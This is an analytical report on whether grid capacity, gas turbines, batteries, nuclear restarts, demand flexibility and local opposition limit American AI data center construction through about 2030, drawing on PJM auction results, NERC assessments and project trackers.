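The IEA expects the power mix in 2030 to be mostly gas in the United States, nearly half coal in China and mostly renewables in the European Union. These are shares of the energy supplied over a whole year, and a solar farm that generates as much in a year as a data center uses can still produce nothing at 7 a.m. in January. Europe may therefore need many gas plants that run for only a few hundred hours a year.

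A data center draws power around the clock, while air conditioners strain the grid on a few hot afternoons and leave spare capacity for most of the year. A steady 1 GW of new demand uses some of that spare capacity every hour, which leaves less power for recharging batteries at night and fewer mild weeks when plants can shut for repairs.

Planners measure spare generating capacity with the reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds expected peak demand. The grid operator PJM has a target of 20%, set so that supply should fall short on only one day in ten years on average. Its forecast peak for the year starting in June 2028 is about 166 GW, so it wants about 199 GW of capacity. The extra 33 GW covers breakdowns and unexpectedly cold weather.

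In the reserve margin, a gigawatt of solar panels counts the same as a gigawatt of nuclear power, so planners also give each kind of plant a capacity credit, the share of its rated output that they count toward meeting demand when supplies are tightest. PJM simulates many combinations of weather and breakdowns, adds a little of one kind of plant, and compares the drop in expected shortages with the drop from a plant that never fails. The credits below come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, and the last column divides 1 GW by each credit.

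| Source | Capacity credit | Capacity needed for 1 GW of steady demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 1.04 GW |
| Gas, combined cycle | 75% | 1.33 GW |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 76% | 1.32 GW |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 59% | 1.69 GW |
| Four-hour battery | 57% | 1.75 GW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 7% | 14.3 GW |

Solar gets so little credit because PJM's shortage risk has moved to winter, when shortages tend to come before sunrise or after sunset. PJM expects winter to account for about 85% of that risk in 2027 and nearly all of it by 2031. Gas plants also do worse in winter because equipment freezes and homes need the same gas for heating. Adding an oil tank raises a gas turbine's credit from 59% to 76%, so fuel supply must be a large part of the problem.

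To supply a 1 GW data center, a developer would more realistically combine solar panels with batteries than build 14.3 GW of panels alone. If the panels average 20% of their rating, 5 GW would produce as much energy as the data center uses in a year and earn 0.35 GW of capacity credit. Adding 1.14 GW of four-hour batteries would earn the remaining 0.65 GW. This combination works only as a small addition to a large grid. On a 15-hour winter night, the data center uses 15 GWh and the batteries hold less than 5 GWh, so other power plants would still supply most of the electricity.

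### North America's ten-year assessment

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. In January 2026 it projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years, with data centers accounting for most of the increase. It projected that winter demand would grow by 246 GW. Utility Dive reports that NERC found a high risk of insufficient reserves in PJM, in Texas, in parts of the Pacific Northwest and in MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and several southern states.

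NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* shows ten-year growth forecasts rising from 55 to 80, 132 and 224 GW over the last four editions. If data centers make up just over half of the latest figure, they would add more than 112 GW in North America by 2035, close to the 120 GW the IEA expects worldwide by 2030.

NERC's assessment relies on utilities' forecasts, and utilities have struggled to separate real projects from duplicate requests. It uses projections from mid-2025, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Switchgear Magazine reported that John Moura, who directs NERC's reliability assessments, called it an early warning, not a prediction of failure, and said the risks were manageable if new plants opened on time.

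Some outlooks have since improved. NERC found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, although analysts quoted in Larson's (2026) *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* called this a reprieve and expected data center demand to bring the problem back by 2030. MISO's outlook improved because the grid operator now expects new generation to grow faster than demand, according to Utility Dive's *Reliability*.

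Existing coal and gas plants have become less dependable. According to NERC data reported by DiGangi (2026) in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, coal plants' unavailable energy rose by 39.8 TWh in 2025 and gas plants' by 19.1 TWh. The combined increase is equivalent to losing 6.7 GW of capacity for the whole year. The loss matters most if it comes during a cold snap, but yearly totals don't show when it occurred.

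### PJM's two failed auctions

PJM buys dependable generation at auction. Plant owners, and customers who agree to cut their demand when asked, offer to be available for a given year, and PJM normally pays all successful bidders in an area the same price. It counts each offer at its capacity credit.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the July 2026 capacity auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6,831 MW short of a requirement of about 156,000 MW. The shortfall was 4.4% of the requirement, or roughly the demand of 14 data centers of 500 MW each. It was slightly larger than the 6,517 MW gap in the December 2025 auction, the first in which the whole region fell short.

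| Year starting in June | Target reserve margin | Actual reserve margin | Price per megawatt-day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

Even with this shortfall against the target, PJM would have 14.7% more capacity than its expected peak demand, and PJM (2026) says it might still serve everyone reliably, with thinner reserves and more risk. Part of the gap comes from a higher target. Against the 17.7% target for 2024, the region would be 3 percentage points short instead of 5.3.

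Caps held down prices in the last three auctions. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price in the July auction would have been about $555 in most of the region and the total cost $29.7 billion, but PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more because bidders had already offered nearly all their capacity. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the year it covers, and a developer that orders a large gas turbine now may wait five years for it, so no price can bring a plant that depends on that order into service by 2028.

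The price cap might still discourage plants that would open later. At $325 a day, 1 MW of credited capacity earns about $119,000 a year, so a gas turbine with a 59% credit would earn about $70,000 per megawatt of its rating. If the turbine costs $2 million per megawatt, which is a guess, those payments would cover 3.5% of its cost each year, before any profit from selling electricity. Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need much more than the capped price (*PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026).

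The July auction obtained 3.7 GW more than the one before, but only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades. Most of the rest came from higher capacity credits and existing plants that had not taken part before. For the auction scheduled for December 2026, PJM has since cut the credit for gas-only turbines from the 67% listed in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* to 59%, and for combined-cycle plants from 78% to 75%. If all gas plants lost as much credit as combined-cycle plants, PJM would count about 2.6 GW less supply from the same plants. But PJM recalculates its requirement for each auction, so the shortfall won't necessarily grow by that amount.

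### How much of the shortfall comes from data centers

PJM blamed the December 2025 shortfall on surging data center demand and supply chain problems. Data centers accounted for 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in forecast peak demand for that auction, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). Without the growth in data center demand, the shortfall would have been much smaller.

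PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or 38%, to data centers. Over four auctions, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts their share at $29.4 billion, or 46%. These shares measure data centers' effect on costs, not on the shortfall. When supply is tight, a little extra demand can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

The monitor linked $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centers, and Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of it came from unbuilt sites. The shortfall depends heavily on whether those sites open on time.

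PJM's shortfall has shrunk twice after closer checks of planned data centers. In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast of the 2027 summer peak by about 4 GW, which cut the December shortfall to about 2.6 GW, according to Utility Dive. The reasons included stricter vetting of large users and new forecasts for electric cars and the economy. After the July auction, PJM planned an emergency "backstop procurement" of about 6,800 MW. Utilities then cut their large-user forecasts, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

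The 630 MW figure is the low end, and the sites removed from the forecast may only have been postponed. PJM raised its ten-year forecast in January while lowering its near-term one. Still, if a lack of power lines delays a data center from 2028 to 2031, the region needs less generation in 2028. Adding the IEA's grid risk to its generation risk would then count the same delay twice.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute PJM's requirement itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, they reconstructed the model behind it and estimated that errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells access to its own grid model, so they have an interest in finding faults in PJM's. But the requirement is important enough to justify an outside check, and PJM's model had been difficult for outsiders to examine.

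The most pessimistic estimate comes from a study for Pennsylvania's utility commission, described in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026). In the study's worst case, PJM would have supply shortages on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times its standard of one day in ten years. Regulators would almost certainly stop connecting data centers, or start cutting their power, before shortages became that frequent, so the worst case is better evidence of future restrictions on data centers than of future blackouts.

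PJM has found it hard to agree on those restrictions. In July its board ordered a registry of large users and an interim service for data centers without enough generation to support them. The board had rejected a voluntary scheme because the scheme might not secure enough capacity (PJM, 2026). Federal regulators approved only part of the backstop plan because they were concerned about who would pay, and PJM postponed an auction it had meant to open on 30 September, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). In November grid operators filed new proposals, including rules for data centers that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026).

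Developers can afford capacity, but they can't easily buy a new power plant by 2028. At the July price, 500 MW of capacity would cost about $59 million a year, which is small for a site that costs at least $20 billion.

### Gas plants at the data center

Some developers plan to generate their own power. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation could power data centers worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Of the proposed onsite capacity, 8% is under construction. Satellite tracking indicates that about a fifth of American projects have started clearing land or building. This share is larger because it counts projects instead of gigawatts and includes land clearing.

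A hypothetical 500 MW site would need 650 to 850 MW of turbines, including spare capacity. At a rough estimate of $2,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The price is uncertain in a seller's market, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the cost of the data center and its chips.

Fuel costs depend on efficiency. A simple gas turbine turns roughly 36% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and can reach 55% or more, but it takes longer to build and is less suited to a site where the developer wants many small, interchangeable units. If the site averages 80% of its full demand and gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel would cost about $133 million a year with simple turbines and $87 million with a combined-cycle plant. Many developers would pay the extra $46 million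 a year to open sooner.

Air permits can reduce that time advantage. Under American law, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally needs a stricter permit, and the threshold for some kinds of plant is 100 tons. Simple turbines supplying the imagined site might emit around 550 tons a year with low-emission burners alone, or about 120 tons with catalysts added to clean the exhaust. The 250-ton threshold was an obstacle for the developers of Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

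The site also needs about 90 million cubic feet of gas a day. Unless the developer has paid for guaranteed pipeline capacity, the pipeline company may have enough gas for the site in July but none to spare on the coldest days. Storing diesel at the site helps only if the turbines can burn it and the air permit allows it. The turbine shortage adds to these delays, and the IEA doubts that onsite gas is necessarily faster for data centers at large scale.

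The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz affected gas buyers unevenly. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas had passed through the strait before the crisis, mostly from Qatar to Asia. When those shipments stop, Asian and European buyers compete for the remaining cargoes and prices rise in both regions. American prices react much less, because export terminals can liquefy only a limited amount of gas and the rest stays in North America. The crisis therefore made gas-powered sites in the United States relatively more attractive. The IEA said in April that the broader effects were still unknown but could influence where companies build data centers and which fuels they choose.

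Doubling the gas price would add only $133 million a year to the imagined site's costs with simple turbines. Turbines, permits and pipeline space are likely to limit an AI company more than the price of fuel does.

### Batteries

The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. That figure measures how much power the batteries could deliver at once, but not how long they could sustain it. A battery installed to smooth the rapid swings in power demand from AI training may hold only a few minutes' supply, too little to help in a shortage that lasts all evening.

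PJM gives a four-hour battery a credit of 57% and a ten-hour battery 76%, so storing two and a half times as much energy raises the credit by only a third. Winter shortages can last many hours, and the grid may have little spare power for recharging between the morning and evening peaks.

If all 25 GW could run for four hours and received PJM's credit, they would count as about 14 GW of dependable generation. Their actual contribution will probably be much smaller, because operators want to keep batteries charged for their own emergencies. Batteries that can run for longer may change this. The IEA notes that a data center operator recently signed up for the largest battery project ever by stored energy, four times the previous record.

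### Nuclear deals and nuclear power

Nuclear plants suit data centers well because they run steadily and have a 96% capacity credit. Technology companies have signed many agreements to buy nuclear power, but some of the largest cover reactors that were already running. Those contracts may keep an old plant open, but they don't add new capacity to the grid by themselves.

Restarts and new reactors do add supply. The dates below are targets that the companies had announced by late 2025.

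| Plant | Buyer and date of deal | Capacity | Target for first power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | Microsoft, September 2024 | 835 MW | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google, October 2025 | 615 MW | Early 2029 |
| Small reactors by Kairos Power | Google, October 2024 | 500 MW by 2035 | 2030 |
| Small reactors by X-energy | Amazon, October 2024 | More than 5 GW by 2039 | Early 2030s |

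The two restarts would add 1.45 GW before 2030, enough for about three 500 MW sites, but this capacity may not all count as dependable supply on time. PJM's July auction for the year starting in June 2028 secured only 125 MW more nuclear capacity than the previous auction, so it probably did not include the 835 MW Crane plant.

Small reactors can contribute very little by 2030. Developers hope to speed up construction by making more of each reactor in a factory, but they first have to license, build and test the early units. Amazon's agreement is more than three times as large as the two restarts combined, yet most of its power would come in the 2030s.

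### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Data centers could also connect sooner if they used less grid power in the few hours when supply is short. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated this potential in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), which covers 22 grid regions that serve about 95% of American peak demand. These grids are built to meet peak demand, so on average they run at only about half their capacity.

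For each region, Norris and colleagues added a constant new demand to past hourly records and calculated how much of it operators would have to cut to stay below the existing seasonal peaks. The grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Most cuts would be partial and last about two hours on average.

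Even the lowest figure is more than the roughly 50 GW that all the large AI sites now under construction worldwide will need. But the Duke estimate does not account for whether local lines and substations could carry the power to particular sites. It also assumes that existing peaks are a safe limit, which is a weaker assumption in PJM now that its reserves are below target. The estimate is best read as an upper bound on what flexibility could do without new power plants.

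In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or rescheduling less urgent work. Google agreed the same year to reduce AI workloads at some sites when two American utilities need it to. According to Energy Central, the US Energy Department allowed PJM in May 2026 to curtail data centers and other large users. The Phoenix trial shows that Emerald AI's software can work on a small cluster, but a 500 MW site would have hundreds of times as many chips and many more customers to satisfy.

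The market has not yet produced much more flexible demand. Capacity from customers who agree to cut their electricity use fell by 277 MW in PJM's July auction, even though the price reached the maximum allowed. PJM credits these customers with 90% of the reduction they promise, a much higher share than a gas turbine gets for its capacity, so a low credit does not explain the limited supply.

Data center operators object that cutting their power could interrupt essential services. One industry representative, quoted in New Project Media's *PJM to expedite emergency backstop procurement*, mentioned medical records, 911 systems and traffic lights. These are good reasons not to cut power to every data center without warning, but much weaker reasons to protect a site that trains AI models, since operators can save a training run's progress and resume it later. Sites that answer users' questions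 are harder to pause, although companies can send some of the work to another region.

A more serious objection is that idle AI chips are expensive. The hypothetical 500 MW site costs $20 billion to $25 billion, which is about $500,000 an hour if its owner writes it off over five years. Giving up 0.25% of the year's energy would be equivalent to losing about 22 hours of operation, or $11 million. By the same measure, opening six months earlier would be worth about $2 billion, and even 13 full days without power would cost only about $160 million.

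Operators may still refuse to let the utility cut their power if their contracts promise customers constant service or if the utility won't limit how often it can do so. Batteries and backup generators would keep the chips running, but air permits often restrict how many hours diesel generators may run outside emergencies.

Cuts in data center demand also need to be controlled. If many data centers switch to their batteries at once after a brief voltage dip, the grid suddenly has too much generation and its frequency rises. Utility Dive reports that NERC has issued its highest level of alert, requiring action on such losses of demand. A site that can reduce its draw gradually on request is therefore more useful to a grid operator than one that can only disconnect.

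## What project records show about local opposition

Developers can pay extra for a transformer or reserve a turbine years ahead, but they can't build where the local government refuses permission. Local opposition ended plans for about $130 billion of American data centers in the third quarter of 2026, by the highest count. Some of those projects would have failed anyway, and developers will build others somewhere else, so the loss of computing capacity is smaller than the total planned.

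### How residents can stop a data center

Elected officials can refuse a rezoning or a special permit for broad reasons such as traffic or the loss of farmland. Where the zoning already allows data centers, officials only check that the plans follow the code. In August 2025, several hundred people came to a commissioners' meeting in Monroe County, Georgia, and the commissioners voted 5–0 against rezoning land for a roughly $6 billion data center.

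Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, examined this case and 45 other AI projects that opponents stopped or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Only seven ended in a formal denial. In 20 cases the developer withdrew before the vote, which can shorten the wait to reapply. Google withdrew a $1 billion proposal in Indianapolis minutes before the council's decision in September 2025, so it could apply again after three months instead of the year required after a denial. But officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 to refuse a developer's request to withdraw and then 6–1 to deny the project.

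Officials can also change the rules after approving a site. In April 2024 the board of Peculiar, Missouri, voted 6–0 to rezone land for a $1.5 billion data center. Six months later it unanimously removed data centers from the town's zoning code. A moratorium is a milder step, in which a government temporarily stops accepting or approving applications, usually while it writes new rules. Projects that already have permits can normally go ahead.

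Opponents who sue usually argue that officials broke the rules on notice, hearings or public records, because judges rarely overturn a zoning decision just for being unwise. Developers also sue. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, yet construction began weeks later. The developer had sued the township, which settled.

Voters can replace officials who approve data centers. In February 2023, the town council of Warrenton, Virginia, voted 4 to 3 to approve an Amazon data center. All four members who voted for it lost their seats in November 2024. The new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal. In many states, residents can also petition for a recall election to remove officials before their terms end, or for a referendum on the rezoning itself.

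Utility hearings are usually a weaker tool for opponents. State commissions rule on new power lines and often on special electricity contracts, and residents can testify. But a commission mostly considers cost and reliability, so it may approve power for a data center that nearly everyone at the hearing opposes. A state or national government can also impose its own ban or take the decision away from local officials.

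### Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway was a plan by the developers QTS and Compass for up to 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres in Prince William County, Virginia, next to the Manassas Civil War battlefield. In June 2023 the chair of the county board, who supported the plan, lost her party's primary to a candidate who opposed it. The outgoing board still approved the rezoning that December, voting 4 to 3 with one abstention after a meeting of more than 24 hours.

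Homeowners and a battlefield preservation group sued. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. The developers appealed, but at the end of 2025, two years after winning the vote, they still had no secure right to build.

The judge ruled on the faulty notice, not on whether the land was suitable for data centers. A county can fix a faulty notice by advertising correctly and voting again, which might take a few months if the same officials are still in charge. In Prince William County, the new board chair opposed the project, so the mistake was much harder to fix.

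### Project Blue

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres near Tucson for a data center called Project Blue. Beale Infrastructure was the developer, and local reporters identified Amazon as the intended user. The plan depended on Tucson annexing the land and supplying it with water. After crowded public meetings, the city council unanimously rejected the plan in August.

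Beale kept the site but gave up the city's water. It switched to a cooling system that needs very little water, although such systems tend to use more electricity. In December 2025, state regulators approved an agreement for the local utility to supply 286 MW, despite residents' objections.

The council's vote delayed the project by some months and changed its design, but didn't end it. Yet Gutierrez includes Project Blue among the 46 stopped or stalled projects. A project can reasonably belong on that list in the month it is refused and no longer belong a year later, so totals that add up several years of refusals will overstate the permanent loss.

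### Meta in Zeewolde

Meta planned a data center on 166 hectares in Zeewolde, a Dutch farming town of about 23,000 people. The data center would have used 1,380 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 158 MW on average. The town council approved the zoning in December 2021. But the national government owned part of the land, and the Dutch senate asked the government not to cooperate until it had a national policy on data centers.

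In February 2022 the government announced a nine-month halt to new permits for the largest data centers. A local party that opposed the project won the town's election in March. Meta paused its plans that month and gave them up in July. The government later allowed data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 MW in only two areas, both in the north of the country.

Zeewolde's residents succeeded partly because the dispute became national. A national ban also makes it harder for developers to move a project to the next town, as they usually do in the United States when a town refuses one. Opponents elsewhere in Europe are now trying to organize across borders. After the American midterm elections, the trade publication DCD reported plans for two days of protests across Europe (*Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe*).

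### What the trackers count

Three organizations publish most of the figures on American projects. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, sells detailed reports on the subject. The news company Heatmap sells a database, Heatmap Pro. Relae, the climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, published Gutierrez's study, which advises developers to plan for community concerns much earlier. All three would benefit if developers saw opposition as a serious business risk, although that doesn't mean their counts are wrong.

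| Tracker | Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Less than $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |
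| Relae | January 2024–mid-May 2026 | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Fortune reported Data Center Watch's total for 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the first-quarter figures, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives those for the second quarter. Opposition may have eased in the spring, when the count fell from 75 projects to 45, but Heatmap's figures show cancellations speeding up in the summer, and Relae's third-quarter count was more than double the seven projects it had recorded a year earlier.

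A blocked project has lost its approval or its developer, while a delayed one may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, attributes only $18 billion of that total to blocked projects. Many news stories have since quoted the combined figures as if developers had lost all of that investment.

Heatmap avoids this problem by counting only cancellations. It surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, according to its *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Its total probably understates planned investment, because only about 60% of projects disclose that figure. It also leaves out some projects that state moratoria have stalled.

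Heatmap's third-quarter total of $130 billion is about twice Relae's $64 billion. Gutierrez used narrower criteria for Relae's total, counting only projects that were at least 100 MW or had a stated AI purpose, and only when public records showed that opposition had caused the outcome. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

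The total value of the projects on Relae's list is now about $271 billion. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, but that must be an error for billion. The upper estimate through mid-May was $172 billion, and the third quarter added $64 billion. Those sum to $236 billion, which leaves a plausible $35 billion for the six weeks between mid-May and the start of the third quarter.

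It's often hard to tell why a developer gave up on a project. A company that can't find a tenant or a grid connection may withdraw during a public fight, and people who track projects will then attribute the withdrawal to local opposition. Trackers can also undercount the effect of opposition, because they can't include the sites that some developers never announce because they expect a fight.

### Moratoria in 2026

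State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered a statewide moratorium. Data Center Watch reports that Maine came within one House vote of a ban. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, according to Quartz (2026).

New York went furthest when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on 14 July on discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The law firm Foley (2026) notes that the order exempts some uses, such as medical care and education, and has no fixed end date. It lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had also passed a broader bill, covering data centers of 20 MW or more, which still awaited her signature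 on 2 September.

The effect on national construction is small, because New York isn't a major location for AI data centers. Linklaters, another law firm, puts the state's requests at nearly 12 GW in May 2026, about 1% of the requests from large users nationwide. Texas matters far more. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes Governor Greg Abbott's audit of the state's queue as a pause on grid connections too, and Heatmap counts it as a moratorium. But the audit has a different purpose from New York's measure, and it might even help the remaining developers connect sooner if it removed speculative requests.

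Local pauses are much more common. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. The most important pause is in Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia cluster. DCD reported that the county's board voted in September to pause new applications, and that a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium a month later.

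Many of the other pauses do not currently block any project. Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned "mega data centers" in November, although it had no applications for one. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no proposal when it adopted a moratorium through 2031. Harpersville, Alabama, acted because developers had approached neighboring towns. Such measures leave developers fewer places to consider in future, but the number of measures is a poor guide to how much construction they have prevented.

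Officials also disagree about how long a pause should last. In Memphis, Tennessee, the council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 vote, then passed a 135-day one 7–5. That is shorter than a normal zoning process, so it might barely delay a developer with other work to do on the site. Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium until the end of June 2027, which is more of an obstacle.

### The November 2026 elections

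Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November. Including earlier votes, 46 of 47 measures ended in favor of tighter controls, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Ohio had 21 of the November measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four Ohio cities that banned data centers using more than 25 MW and five that banned them entirely. A community in Wisconsin now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The only result against new restrictions came from Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

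The 46-to-1 record is overwhelming, but it comes from places where people cared enough to put the question on the ballot. Several of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. Most of the Ohio bans apply to small cities, so a developer could build in a township a few miles away if the township didn't object.

The effect on ordinary races is harder to see. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), found candidates of both parties campaigning on utility bills that they blamed on data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". More than half of voters in DCD's *NBC exit poll* called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but voters who care about data centers may still choose the party they always do. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026)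 judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which seems the safer reading.

Transformer also says strong federal AI legislation has become much more likely. After the election, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centers, the Alabama Reflector reported. Such a bill would need President Trump's signature, so it is unlikely to become law before 2029. State bills are more likely to pass in 2027, because a governor and legislature that agree can act within months.

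### How much of the pipeline opposition affects

Heatmap counted 25 data center projects canceled in 2025, which together would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 2% of the 241 GW that developers had announced in the United States by the end of that year.

The share is larger for 2026, but Heatmap gives that year's total in dollars, which are hard to convert to gigawatts. It reports that cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, at about $130 billion, exceeded those of all 2025, so the 2025 projects were worth less than $28 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $260 billion canceled through September 2026 represents more than 9 GW. If the announced sums mostly cover buildings and electrical equipment and leave out the chips, $12 billion per gigawatt may be closer, and the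 total would be about 22 GW.

About 40% of projects don't disclose their investment. If those projects were as large and as likely to fail as the others, the range would rise to roughly 16–36 GW. Opposition probably canceled between 4% and 15% of announced American capacity in the first nine months of 2026.

Many of the canceled projects would have failed anyway for lack of money, tenants or power, so local opposition did not necessarily prevent 4–15% of construction. Only about a third of announced capacity was in active development at the end of 2025. If a third of the canceled capacity would otherwise have opened, the loss is between 3 and 12 GW, before subtracting any capacity that moves elsewhere. A third may be too low, because developers who have reached a public hearing have usually done more work than those who have only announced a project.

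Most of the loss would also come years later. If a site like the hypothetical 500 MW one is refused zoning at the end of 2026, the lost capacity would otherwise have opened 51 months later, in early 2031. This year's cancellations can therefore have little effect on the IEA's projection for 2030, and would affect the years just after it more.

The real estate firm CBRE found record construction in the main American data center markets in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta had passed Northern Virginia in the amount under construction. CBRE now names local approvals as a constraint alongside power and fiber-optic connections, but most of the buildings going up in 2026 got their approvals before opposition became so widespread.

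More cancellations are likely. Heatmap estimates that about $1 trillion of investment faces sustained or meaningful opposition, and that around half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were eventually canceled. This doesn't mean that another $500 billion will be canceled, because the $260 billion already canceled is only 21–26% of the contested total, depending on whether the $1 trillion includes it. Either the largest projects survive more often or many of them haven't reached a decision yet.

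### What it costs to move

None of the published counts records whether refused projects move to another site, so no one knows what share does. Individual cases show that some do. In April 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, after planners in two neighboring cities wrote letters opposing it. That August it announced a larger campus, of up to 1.8 GW, elsewhere in Buckeye. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. A few months later, nearby Mount Pleasant, where the company was already building, approved 15 more data centers.

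Neither company said the later project directly replaced the earlier one, and Microsoft might have built in Mount Pleasant anyway. If so, the refusal in Caledonia reduced Microsoft's total capacity, at least until it finds another site.

The timetable for the hypothetical 500 MW site gives a rough idea of the delay if the developer begins work at a new site only after losing the old one.

| What happens at the first site | Grid at the new site | Opening | Delay |
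|---|---|---|---|
| Officials approve it | No move | Month 63 | None |
| Officials refuse it in month 12 | Needs a new line | Month 75 | 12 months |
| Officials refuse it in month 12 | Existing line has room | Month 63 | None |
| A court cancels the approval in month 32 | Needs a new line | Month 95 | 32 months |

An early refusal need not set a developer back if the next site has a better grid connection. The last case uses the timing of the Digital Gateway, where the court ruled 20 months after the vote. By then a developer may have paid for design work and equipment and lost its place in other queues. A quick, final refusal is much better for the developer than an approval that a court might overturn.

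A developer that already holds land in several places loses less time than the table suggests, because it can speed up work at another site. Smaller firms with only one site are more exposed to delays. Switching sites will get harder as restrictions spread, because sites with good power connections are scarce and many are in the existing clusters where residents are most tired of data centers.

Developers may look for places where they expect less resistance. Only 2 of the 46 projects that Gutierrez studied were near communities in the poorest fifth of the country by the government's measure, and only 4 were near those in the top fifth for the share of residents who aren't white. If projects were spread evenly, there would be about nine of each. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most at risk from pollution are the least likely to stop a project. That may well be true, but the study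 doesn't compare these 46 sites with all the places where developers proposed to build, and developers may have proposed fewer data centers in poor areas.

### What developers offer in return

Companies have responded to local opposition with promises about money, water and electricity. In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay the full cost of the power and grid upgrades that its data centers need and not to ask for local property tax reductions. Other companies offer jobs, new water pipes, or funds for schools and parks.

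It is unclear whether such offers win approval. Gutierrez argues that benefit packages negotiated late often fail, but the study covers only projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so it includes none where a package worked. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) reports that many projects are advancing with promises of jobs and tax revenue, but it doesn't show that the promises made the difference. A fair test would compare similar proposals with and without an early offer, and no one seems to have done this.

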